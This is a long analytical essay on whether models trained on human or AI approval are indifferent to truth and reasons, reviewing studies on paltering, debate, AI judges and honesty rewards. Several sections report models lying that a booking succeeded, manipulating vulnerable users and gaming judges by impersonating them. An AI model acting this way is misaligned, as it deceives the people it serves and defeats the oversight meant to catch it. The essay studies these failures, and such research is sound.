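Liang and colleagues take the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced with indifference to truth. A liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care either way. To measure this in a model, they compare what it claims with what it appears to believe. They estimate its belief by asking a multiple-choice question and recording the probability it gives to the statement being true. Their Bullshit Index is

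1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. Write p for the belief, and count the claim as 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. Then

r = (average p for asserted statements − average p for denied statements) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs and q is the share of statements the model asserts.

Suppose a model asserts half of a set of statements, with an average belief of 0.8 in those it asserts and 0.3 in those it denies, and that σ is 0.3. The correlation is 0.83 and the index is 0.17. If training leads the model to assert 90% of the same statements, with average beliefs of 0.56 and 0.46, the correlation falls to 0.1 and the index rises to 0.9. This can happen without any change in the model's beliefs if its claims come to depend less on them.

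The formula uses the size of r without its sign, so a model that always asserts the opposite of its belief also gets an index near zero. Such a model makes false claims, but not out of indifference to the truth. A model that sincerely reports a mistaken belief gets a low index too, so the index alone can't show whether a model tracks the facts.

Preference training raised the index by about 0.29, but the models' beliefs, measured in this way, did not become much less accurate. The trained model could still pick out the truth in a multiple-choice question, but what it told customers depended less on the truth. Whether such probabilities amount to beliefs is debatable, but this doesn't affect the main result, which comes from comparing the model's claims directly with the facts in its table.

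The researchers also estimated how much worse users' purchases turned out when an answer contained each of several misleading features, holding the others constant. After training, the most harmful was paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. An investment adviser palters by praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its high risks. Training made paltering more common, and the harm associated with it rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale of benefit to the user.

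Paltering is a problem for any defence of preference training that relies on raters' respect for truth. A rater could check every sentence of a paltering answer, find no falsehood and approve it, even though it left out the consideration that mattered most to the decision. The rater would notice the omission only if they knew which reasons were missing.

This evidence has several limits. The shopping task deliberately set honesty against pleasing the customer, and the trained models and shopping situations came from the same earlier paper. Training raised the frequency of four misleading features by 27 to 58 percentage points in the shopping task, but by only 8 to 10 points across a wider set of 100 assistant roles and by 4 to 10 points on political questions. An AI judge identified these features. It usually agreed with the majority of human judges, but those judges often disagreed with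 one another.

Liang and colleagues also tested larger commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found the same kinds of misleading answers. They didn't compare these models before and after preference training, so the results don't show how much that training contributed.

### Learning which users to mislead

The users who rate a chatbot's replies are often the people those replies influence, and the model may know a good deal about them from the conversation. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model can learn from such ratings.

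Another AI model simulated each user and scored the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained Llama 3 8B on both sets, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

The model had already gone through safety training, and at first it behaved well in nearly all of the situations. But when every simulated user's ratings rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. In one set of conversations, the model tried to make a booking for the user with software that always failed. The user couldn't see the failure and gave a low rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

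In the most important experiment, users talked to the model about problems such as gambling, drinking and violent impulses. The researchers made 98% of the users reward sensible advice and the other 2%, the vulnerable users, reward encouragement of the harmful behaviour. The model received a short profile of each user, which described the vulnerable users as easily convinced and the others as independent. After training, the model encouraged the vulnerable users' harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

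The profiles may have made this too easy, since they all but identified the users the model could exploit. Williams and colleagues therefore ran other versions in which half of the users were vulnerable. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to exploit users who liked red. In another, vulnerable and non-vulnerable users began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

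Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem. After training with 2% vulnerable users, the model scored no differently on them than before. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

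The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful encouragement as being for the user's own good, although its training had not included any written reasoning. A model can therefore give reasons for an answer that its rewards would have led it to give anyway.

Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned the harmful behaviours. But the study had no real users, and some of the situations were artificial, like the booking software that never worked. The results show that this kind of training can produce selective manipulation, but not how often it does so in commercial chatbots.

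### Why average competence is not enough

The experiment with 2% vulnerable users shows that a few bad raters can do considerable harm even when most raters judge well, which a defender of preference training might deny. Suppose 98% of users prefer sound advice to harmful encouragement in 95% of comparisons, and the other 2% prefer it in only 5%. Users then prefer sound advice in 93% of all comparisons, so they are very good judges on average.

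Under the Bradley-Terry formula, sound advice earns 2.9 points more reward than harmful encouragement with most users and 2.9 points less with vulnerable ones. If the model can't tell users apart, only the average difference matters, and it favors sound advice by 2.8 points. Training then removes almost all of the harmful encouragement for all users, including the vulnerable ones, so the defender is right in this case.

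Now suppose the model can tell users apart and initially gives harmful encouragement in 1% of conversations with each group. Under the reweighting formula, at a pressure of λ = 3, it gives harmful encouragement to nearly 99% of the vulnerable users and to almost nobody else. The users' average competence is still 93%, because the users haven't changed. The overall rate of harmful replies is only about 2%, so a developer who reads 100 random conversations will find about two of them.

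The model can therefore do well by giving each group what that group approves of. High average competence limits the harm only if the model cannot detect where approval is a poor guide. Otherwise, competence has to be high within each group the model can recognise.

Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. It can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters. There are exceptions, such as when paid raters hold the conversations themselves and so reveal something about themselves.

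Even when raters are anonymous, the model can see the question, so it can learn to be accurate on topics that raters judge well and merely plausible on others. The same can happen within a topic. Raters may know that exercise often helps a painful knee but not when to give up on it. The model could then give good advice to most people who ask about knee pain but bad advice to a woman who has already exercised for a year without relief.

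## Whether better judgement by raters closes the gap

If preference training goes wrong where raters approve wrong answers, helping raters judge better should make the trained model track reasons better. Wen and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, since false approvals rose much less when the reward came from an answer key. Most questions have no answer key, so researchers have looked for ways to help people or AI models judge well without one.

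There are two ways to test a method of helping raters. The easier one is to give raters a fixed set of answers and see whether they judge more of them correctly with the help. The other is to train a model on the assisted raters' judgements and check its answers against the facts. A method can pass the first test and still fail the second, because training makes a model favour whichever answers the assisted raters still overrate. Most studies have used only the first test.

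### Feedback after the consequences

A rater who approves advice on the spot has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the shopping task described earlier, therefore delays the rating until after a simulated outcome. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. The customer then learns the outcome, for example that the new television lacks the 8K screen they needed, and rates the assistant. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger open model, plays the customer and simulates the outcomes.

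This changes the step from reasons to rater. An immediate rating reflects

expected benefit, given what the customer believes after the conversation

while a hindsight rating reflects

expected benefit, given what the simulator predicts without reading the conversation

An assistant can improve the immediate rating by raising the customer's hopes, but this doesn't improve the hindsight rating, because the simulator isn't given the assistant's claims. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even if the simulator is inaccurate. Training can still pass the simulator's mistakes on to the model, though. If the simulator wrongly predicted that exercise ruins arthritic knees, hindsight ratings would reward advice to rest.

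They then had 200 real people shop with a version of Llama 3 8B trained on either immediate or hindsight ratings. Participants rated the assistant twice, before and after buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement. An unsuitable purchase scored −1, a suitable one scored up to 1 depending on its price, and buying nothing scored 0.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
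|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have thought the two models equally good. This result is evidence about the trained model as well as the rater. It comes from real readers, although the raters in training were simulated. The benefit also carried over a little to other tasks. On a set of tests for invented information, the model averaged 0.44 before either kind of training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings.

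Shopping suits this method unusually well because buyers can easily check whether a television has an 8K screen. The woman with the painful knee would need months to find out whether exercise had worked, and she would never learn how surgery would have gone. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing more before the second rating, so that rating could not penalise an assistant for talking someone out of a good purchase. An outcome is also only indirect evidence of whether the assistant had good reasons for its recommendation. A customer whose television turns out to be suitable will approve of the assistant even if it recommended the television by luck.

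### Critiques and debate

A second model can also help raters before any consequences are known, by looking for mistakes in the answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming problems and logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic using the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged solutions without a critic's response.

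The critic helped in three of the five model pairings, raising the judge's score for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones by 7 to 16 points out of 100. Most of the improvement came from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions, the kind of error that had grown in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The rate of that error fell by 7 to 10 points, while the rate of rejecting correct solutions hardly changed. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single written critique gave most of the benefit.

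In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judge also checked the solution less often when a critic was present, and tended to report the critic's disagreement without testing it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critique helps only if the critic knows more than the judge and the judge verifies the critique's claims, though they caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

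*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who rated the factual accuracy of answers did better with AI assistance than without it, but no better than the AI rater alone. The best results came from using the AI's rating when it was confident and the assisted person's rating otherwise. This method requires the AI's confidence to be a good guide to its accuracy, and the researchers had no separate data for setting the confidence threshold.

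Debate, proposed in 2018, has two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. Its supporters hope that lies are easier to refute than to defend. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) provides some evidence for this, since models were most persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But the models sometimes produced better arguments for the opposite side, and debaters that share a false belief would be most persuasive when defending it.

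Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 people across five experiments. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken view. After reading a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, participants chose the correct statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. In a separate group that questioned a single adviser, who might be arguing for either side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

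The debate group's gain looks larger partly because the group started below the 50% that guessing would give, and its final accuracy was still modest. Combining the independent votes of several participants who had read the debate raised accuracy to 62.5%, or 65.3% when more confident votes got more weight. Letting participants discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

### Training a model against a critic

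These experiments measured judges' performance. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained the debaters, but it also tested whether judges reached better verdicts. There is much less evidence that debate improves the trained model's own answers. The most direct evidence is in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI model supplies the approval.

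The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts in the solution's favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that attacked the solution, and the critic's reward was the share of verdicts against the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

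Without the critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text. With the critic, the judge's verdicts remained a good guide to correctness for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the peak accuracy lost by relying on the weak judge.

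The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. But some of the lasting accuracy may simply be due to slower training. For stability, the researchers trained the debate version in steps a quarter of the usual size and spent only half of its training on solutions. Each stage therefore probably put less optimisation pressure on the solutions, which could have delayed the decline. Slower training doesn't explain the higher peak as easily.

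The critic did not become a reliable guide to errors. In one version it was instructed to confirm correct solutions but was rewarded for defeating them, and by late in training it rarely did confirm them. In early trials the judge was swayed by length, so the critiques grew longer and won almost every time until the researchers limited them to 150 words. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver rebut the critique then restored much of the lost accuracy.

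Kenton and colleagues also tried having the judge choose between two solutions, which is the usual way to collect preferences. The model learned to exploit this judge faster than it did a judge that assessed a single solution, because the judge choosing between two often preferred a solution for something other than its correctness.

The experiment judged only final answers in mathematics, so a solution that reached the right number through faulty reasoning counted as correct. It therefore doesn't show whether the critic improved the model's reasons. The researchers expect persuasive arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones on questions without a definite answer.

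### Explicit criteria and AI raters

Experts and written criteria are meant to correct raters who know too little or attend to the wrong things. A doctor's checklist for answers about knee pain could include whether the answer says when to stop relying on exercise. A rater who had never thought of that could then notice when an answer left it out. This helps against paltering, which works by leaving things out. But the checklist is limited by what its author knows, and experts often disagree, as Jha found. A model can also satisfy an item without having grounds for what it writes, as with the invented vital signs in Dandapanthula and colleagues' experiment.

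Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, measured how rubrics affect AI raters' judgements. They used a large open model's verdicts as the standard and had that model write a rubric for each prompt. These rubrics raised a smaller judge's agreement with the standard from 42 to 61, on a scale where 100 is perfect. After training on the large model's verdicts, the smaller judge scored 88 without rubrics and 90 with them.

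The researchers then trained models against the judge that scored 90. The models' rewards from that judge rose, but the standard judge eventually rated their answers lower. A different judge, which wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, had a similar agreement score of 89, yet models trained against it kept improving by the standard judge's ratings. The agreement scores, measured on a fixed set of answers, did not predict this difference.

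When the researchers read the answers from a model trained against the reasoning judge, they found that it had learned to mislead AI judges about the quality of its writing. It misled both the standard judge and GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. The model had only 8 billion parameters, but it outscored several much larger ones on a creative writing test that GPT-4.1 marked. If the researchers had trusted the scores, they would have wrongly reported that the reasoning judge had solved the problem.

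AI raters have other biases. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work which found that strong AI judges matched people's preferences more than 80% of the time, but were influenced by the order of the answers and favoured long answers and their own writing. Debate doesn't reliably correct AI judges either. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, made no clear difference to several other models, and lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

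When developers replace people with AI raters, the inheritance argument needs another step:

reasons → human judgement → AI rater → trained model

How much this matters depends on where the AI rater's sensitivity to reasons comes from. Suppose it comes only from imitating people's approval, and the AI rater approves 80% of the answers people approve and 20% of those they reject. In the earlier example, truth raised the chance of human approval by 63 percentage points. It would raise the chance of the AI rater's approval by only 63 × (0.8 − 0.2), or about 38 points.

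AI raters also learn from sources other than human approval. Their training data includes medical textbooks, and developers may have trained them on problems with checkable answers. The AI raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* judged factual accuracy better than people did. That would be surprising if they only imitated typical human verdicts, although an imitator can beat individual raters by averaging out their scattered mistakes. AI raters therefore probably get some of their sensitivity to reasons from human approval and some from other sources. The proportions probably differ between arithmetic, where programs can check the answers, and advice about an operation.

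Using several AI raters helps less if they are copies of one model. Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to begin with either true or false beliefs and had them discuss debates in panels of seven. When all seven were the same model, minority judges abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they abandoned a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

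### Rewarding honest reports

Another approach, the Bayesian Truth Serum, does without raters. Drazen Prelec devised this scoring method in 2004 to encourage honest survey answers where nobody can check them. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how often others will give it. An answer scores well if it is more common than the respondents predicted. The method assumes that people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so those who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do.

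Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used this score as a reward. A model received a true-or-false question together with a user's opinion and produced 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction. A response's reward was

ln(actual share giving its answer / predicted share giving it) − prediction error

where the predicted share is a geometric mean of the group's predictions, and the prediction error is the KL divergence between the actual split and that response's own prediction. If every response predicts an even split but 60% answer "true", the first term is about +0.18 for "true" and −0.22 for "false". Siding with the user earns no bonus for being common if the group already expects many responses to do it.

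After training with a reward that used neither correct answers nor anyone's approval, a small open model called SmolLM3 changed its answer to suit the user on 4% of test questions, down from 23%. Its accuracy under such pressure rose from 80% to 93%. But three of the four other models tested showed little change on these questions. Training on examples with known correct answers cut the rate to 1% with about an eightieth of the compute, so the new method makes most sense where the correct answers aren't known.

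The researchers prove that, on average over questions and in very large groups, a sycophantic response scores lower than an honest one if the predictions are accurate. They don't prove that training will reduce sycophancy, which can be rewarded temporarily when predictions are inaccurate. The score also can't distinguish a group that always reports what it believes from one that always reports the opposite. It's unclear why sycophancy fell in their experiments, because rewarding only the predictions reduced it almost as much, and the theory doesn't explain this.

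This method judges the model's answers against its own beliefs, which may be wrong. A model that believed exercise harms arthritic knees could earn its reward by saying so. The method therefore addresses the gap between what a model seems to believe and what it claims, which the Bullshit Index measures, but does not correct mistaken beliefs. The rewards in this experiment also depended only on "true" or "false" answers, so they did not encourage the model to explain its answers well.

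### Whether aids keep pace with persuasion

Developers can build better critics as models improve. Earlier research cited by Elasky and colleagues found that larger models write better critiques, but also produce answers that are harder to criticise. Elasky and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of oversight. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the model, but all four became less successful as the model grew stronger.

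The judge may limit progress more than the critic. In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train critics. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change.

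They also noticed that what a model learned about pleasing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than what it learned about mathematics. They suggest this is because a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If that is true of raters in general, a model can learn their weaknesses from relatively few examples and exploit them widely, but it has to learn the good reasons one subject at a time.

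Critiques should help raters most when an error is hard to find but easy to confirm. If a critic points out that the woman with the painful knee has already exercised for a year, a rater can check this in her message and mark down an answer that ignored it. But if the critic says the answer gets the research on cartilage wrong, and the answer's author denies it, a rater without medical training can only judge which of them sounds more convincing.

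## Whether tracking reasons through approval still counts as indifference

Most of the problems so far come from raters who approve the wrong answers. Suppose instead that raters always gave the most approval to the answer best supported by reasons. A model trained on their approval would give the woman with the painful knee the best advice available. But on Klenk's account, whether an influence is manipulative depends on why it takes the form it does, so the quality of the advice doesn't settle whether the model is indifferent to her reasons.

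### A politician who argues well in order to win

The closest human case comes from the philosopher Moti Gorin. A politician gives voters rational arguments but doesn't care whether the arguments are true. She uses them because she thinks they are the most promising way to win the election. In discussing the case, Klenk imagines a trickster who discovers that voters are rational and fully informed, and so switches from tricks to good arguments. Klenk has "a lingering sense" that the trickster would still be manipulating people, because the trickster would care only about what works.

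If Klenk is right, reliably tracking reasons is not enough to avoid manipulation. The politician's rational, informed voters correspond to perfect raters because they reward only good arguments. Even if she gave them only good arguments for years, she would still count as a manipulator because of why she gave them.

This intuition is weaker than the one about the father who makes his daughter feel guilty. The politician shows voters their reasons, and they weigh them and vote accordingly. One could call her cynical and still deny that she manipulates anyone. The unease might also come from imagining what she would do if the voters were easier to fool.

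### What the test holds fixed

Klenk's test is whether the manipulator would have used the same method even if it had not revealed the audience's reasons. For the politician, the result depends on whether we assume her speech would still win as many votes. Suppose the statistics in her best speech were invented, so that the speech revealed no reasons. If it would win just as many votes, she would give it anyway and fail the test. But informed voters would notice the invention and turn against her, so if the test takes their reaction into account, she would drop the speech and pass.

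The same ambiguity affects the model. Suppose two answers are equally common at the start, one arguing for exercise and one for surgery, and the exercise answer earns three more points of reward. At λ = 1, training raises it to 95% of answers. Now suppose exercise did nothing for knees like this woman's. Perfect raters would know this and give the three extra points to the surgery answer, so training would lower the exercise answer to 5%. If the raters' verdicts didn't change, training would still raise it to 95%.

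In statistical terms, reasons have a large total effect on the model's answers but no direct effect:

total effect of reasons = (effect of reasons on approval) × (effect of approval on answers)

direct effect of reasons, with approval held fixed = 0

Reasons have no direct effect on training, however good the raters are, because the raters give the training algorithm only their choices. So if the test for reason-tracking holds approval fixed, every habit that a model learned purely from approval fails, and no evidence about raters could change that. If the test lets approval respond to the reasons, such a habit passes wherever raters are reason-sensitive.

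Klenk doesn't specify which version to use when glossing the definition. In a note to the 2021 article, Klenk writes that the counterfactual should concern a method's propensity to reveal reasons, not its effectiveness. That suggests changing what the method reveals while keeping its effect fixed. The verdict on the politician supports this reading, since she fails only if the voters' response stays fixed.

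Holding the approval of perfect raters fixed is odd, though, because they would not approve an argument that reveals no reasons. To suppose that they would is to imagine fallible raters instead, so the test measures what would have happened with worse judges.

That tells us something about the politician as she is now, because even while she argues honestly, she is ready to switch to flattery as soon as voters become gullible. A trained model may not have this readiness. Worse raters would have led training to produce a different model, but the finished model doesn't start flattering people when raters become easier to fool. It would resemble the politician if it had learned to recognise people who are easy to persuade and treat them differently, as the models in Williams and colleagues' experiments did. Otherwise, the training process resembles her more than the model does, because it reinforces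 whatever raters prefer.

### How revealing reasons could become the function

A defender can reply that an indifferent process may still produce things that have functions. Natural selection favours only survival and reproduction, yet the heart's function is to pump blood. Training likewise keeps only what wins approval. But if answers won approval by revealing reasons, then revealing reasons explains why the model gives those answers, and may be their function. If so, the model trained by perfect raters would not be manipulative on Klenk's functional reading.

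The reply also challenges the verdict about the politician. Suppose parties had competed for generations before perfect voters, keeping the kinds of speech that won. Good arguments would have survived because they revealed reasons, and a speech could have the function of revealing reasons even if the person giving it wanted only to hold office. Klenk could answer that a person chose this speech, and that her aim explains the choice better than the history of political speeches does. It is contentious whether a model has any such aim, so the case for explaining its output by its history is stronger.

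The argument still has to show that training selected answers for revealing good reasons, not merely for appearing to. Raters who make no mistakes during training rule out the second possibility if they would have caught any answer that only appeared to reveal good reasons. But if they made no mistakes only because no answer was deceptive enough to fool them, their record can't establish which kind of answer training favoured. Real raters who judge easy questions correctly could probably still be fooled, and strong optimisation tends to find the answers that fool them.

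An answer can also be the best supported one without stating any reasons. Perfect raters might approve a bare instruction to try exercise because it is correct, or an argument in clinical statistics that they can follow but the woman can't.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a philosophical critique of RLHF, describes a model that answers 50 trivia questions, each with an internal confidence of 70%, and gets exactly 35 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy perfectly, but it states every answer flatly, so readers can't tell that any of them is doubtful. A rater who checks only whether each answer is the most probable one would approve them all. An answer has the function of revealing reasons to its reader only if raters approve it because it shows the reader which reasons there are and how strong they are.

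### Three places to look for concern with reasons

According to Klenk, a message's words alone don't show whether it is manipulative. "You promised to give it to me!" could be part of a guilt trip or a harmless conversation, and telling them apart probably requires knowing the speaker's motive or how the message came about. For a model's answer, that means looking at what training rewarded.

Suppose perfect raters trained one model, and a clinic's automated sales tests happened to produce another with the same internal settings. Both would give the woman the same answer and respond identically to anything she asked next. If training history determines whether a model manipulates her, the second does and the first doesn't, which is strange because she could expect the same from both.

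Evidence about the history has to show that reasons caused the approval. The most direct experiment would replace the argument in an approved answer with an irrelevant one, keep the conclusion, length and tone the same, and ask raters again. Bharadwaj and colleagues edited answers in this way to study style, but the evidence about reasons is less direct. The preference data analysed by Elhassan and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues suggest that reasons explain some of the raters' choices, but not that they explain all of them.

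The test for indifference could instead be whether reasons affect the answer while the model is producing it. Training by reason-sensitive raters doesn't guarantee this. Even perfect raters might have approved a stock paragraph about exercise because it suited everyone who asked about knees during training. The model could then give the same paragraph to a woman who had already exercised for a year. Conversely, a model could learn from textbooks and mathematics problems to follow evidence, and keep doing so even if its raters had never cared about evidence.

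Researchers can test a model's present processing by changing the facts in the prompt. Liang and colleagues did this and found that preference training made a model's claims depend less on its product table. Another test is to tell the model that its reader is easily persuaded and see whether its arguments get worse. If they did, the model would be showing the politician's kind of readiness to switch. The model's own account of its reasons is weaker evidence, as Williams and colleagues' experiments with self-justifying models showed.

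In 2021 Klenk doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons, arguing that most artificially intelligent machines could not even grasp causation, let alone the more intricate relation of one thing being a reason for another. Liang and colleagues' results count against relying heavily on this argument today. Even a small language model, before the additional preference training, changed its claims sharply when the facts in its table changed. This may not amount to understanding a fact as a reason, but a functional account of manipulation doesn't obviously require such understanding.

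In the 2024 article, Klenk proposes another test, which compares what the system wrote to a user with what it would have written if the aim had been to reveal reasons. A discrepancy suggests indifference. This could expose a flatterer, provided somebody can say what the reason-revealing answer would have been. But where perfect raters approve answers for revealing reasons, the two texts would be the same. They would also be the same for Gorin's politician, since an honest candidate could have given her speeches. A match therefore can't rule out indifference.

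**The developer's aims.** Klenk's 2021 article applies the test to designers. The meditation app Headspace sends users messages called "Mindful Moments". Would the designers have chosen these messages if they had not revealed any reasons for being mindful? If so, perhaps because the messages keep people using the app, they are manipulative. (The article prints "no" as the incriminating answer, apparently by a slip.)

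The same question applies to a chatbot developer that uses preference training. Instructing raters to reward truthfulness is some evidence that the developer cares about reasons, while training on users' thumbs-up votes without checking the results is some evidence of indifference. The developer's choices when approval and accuracy conflict would be stronger evidence, such as whether it releases a version that users like better but that is wrong more often.

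However, these aims explain why a developer chose a training method, while training determines the individual answers. Klenk says that the website owner who relies on A/B testing may manipulate people by being indifferent to how the winning page influences them. A developer who hopes for good reasons but never checks for them is in a similar position. A company might also want its model to give good reasons only because customers will pay for them, much like the politician in Gorin's case. If that motive is enough for indifference, the company would still be indifferent even with careful raters and a responsive model.

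Klenk's functional reading fits the training history best. For the woman deciding about her knee, evidence about how the model produces its advice now is more useful, because it bears on whether the advice would change with her circumstances. A regulator deciding whom to hold responsible would look at the developer's aims.

### The parallel dispute over truth

In a 2024 article, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, even when it is true. Klenk regards bullshit as a kind of manipulation, so the debates about bullshit and manipulation overlap.

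Hicks, Humphries and Slater's argument is meant to work whether or not ChatGPT has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has intentions, they reflect its design, which is to produce convincing, human-sounding text. They accept that true sentences are often likely continuations of a text, which may make the chatbot more accurate than chance. But human bullshitters also say many true things, because truth helps convince people. On this view, a chatbot that was always right could still be indifferent to truth, just as a politician whose arguments were always good could be indifferent to reasons.

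The lack of intentions supports this argument less than it seems to. A thermometer has no intentions, but it would be strange to call it indifferent to temperature, because its function is to show the temperature. Hicks, Humphries and Slater acknowledge that a rock can't care about truth either, and they don't call rocks bullshitters. They add that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like assertions, and that its function is to make that text convincing. The dispute therefore depends on what ChatGPT's function is.

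On that point, they compare the development of ChatGPT's method of producing text to artificial selection and note that philosophers have long connected selection with purpose. But ChatGPT's development also included selection by raters. If selecting for human-sounding text can give a model the function of sounding human, selecting for accuracy could give it the function of being accurate. Their article mostly describes training in text prediction, where the case for indifference is strongest.

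Frankfurt's own definition also requires more than indifference. *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log about the article, quotes Frankfurt's statement that a bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise". Hicks, Humphries and Slater call this "hard" bullshit. They are confident only that chatbots produce "soft" bullshit, which requires indifference to truth but no attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. Gorin's politician probably meets Frankfurt's stricter condition, since she poses as someone who wants to inform voters. If a model's answers did have the function of showing people their reasons, the model would not misrepresent its enterprise by appearing to show them.

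Fisher, Tigard, and Gunkel and Coghlan have replied to the article, but Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, finds that their replies answer the argument only partly or not on its own terms. Routledge objects that the charge of bullshit has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims, and uses several philosophical models of function to explain why it fails. One draws on Larry Wright, for whom a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Another draws on Houkes and Vermaas, who connect the functions of artefacts with people's plans for using them. The choice of model also matters for preference training, because Wright's account focuses on what raters selected, while an account based on plans focuses on what developers and users want from the chatbot.

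Routledge also objects on practical grounds that talk of bullshit is counterproductive in education, because it undermines efforts to reduce the harm AI tools do there and hides what they could be good for. This is a reason to choose the word carefully, but it doesn't bear on whether the models are indifferent to truth.

DeVilling makes a version of the charge directly against approval training. The "polite liar" of the title is a model that courteously and confidently invents things, such as the current time in Tokyo when it has no clock. DeVilling attributes this to "structural indifference", which requires no intention to deceive. DeVilling argues that raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, so truth "carries no gradient" in the reward, meaning that a truer answer doesn't get a higher reward.

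Preference training is indifferent to truth if approval is held fixed. But if approval can respond to truth, training is not indifferent wherever raters notice errors, and truthfulness did raise approval in Sharma and colleagues' data. DeVilling's argument for indifference is conceptual and includes no new measurements. One study cited in support found that evaluators preferred a chatbot's medical answers to physicians' answers. But as DeVilling notes, that study did not assess accuracy separately, so we can't conclude from it that the evaluators preferred style to truth.

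The proposed remedy also makes the indifference look less structural. DeVilling recommends training raters to penalise unjustified claims and to reward a model for admitting what it doesn't know. The aim is to bring expressed confidence into line with the evidence, which DeVilling represents as a ratio:

Φ = expected confidence of the wording / expected support from evidence

A value near 1 means the two are in proportion, and a much higher value means the model is overclaiming. DeVilling admits that measuring evidential support is an unsolved problem. But collecting better preferences is still training on approval, so it could help only if truth can reach the model through raters, as it can according to the inheritance argument.

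### Influence that training encourages

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, propose a definition of manipulation for AI systems that communicate in text, and it doesn't require intent. A system manipulates a person if its message leads the person to respond in a way that benefits the system, and the response results from any of the following:

- The message bypassed the person's rational deliberation.
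- The person adopted a faulty mental state, such as a false belief.
- The person was under pressure, facing a cost from the system for not complying.

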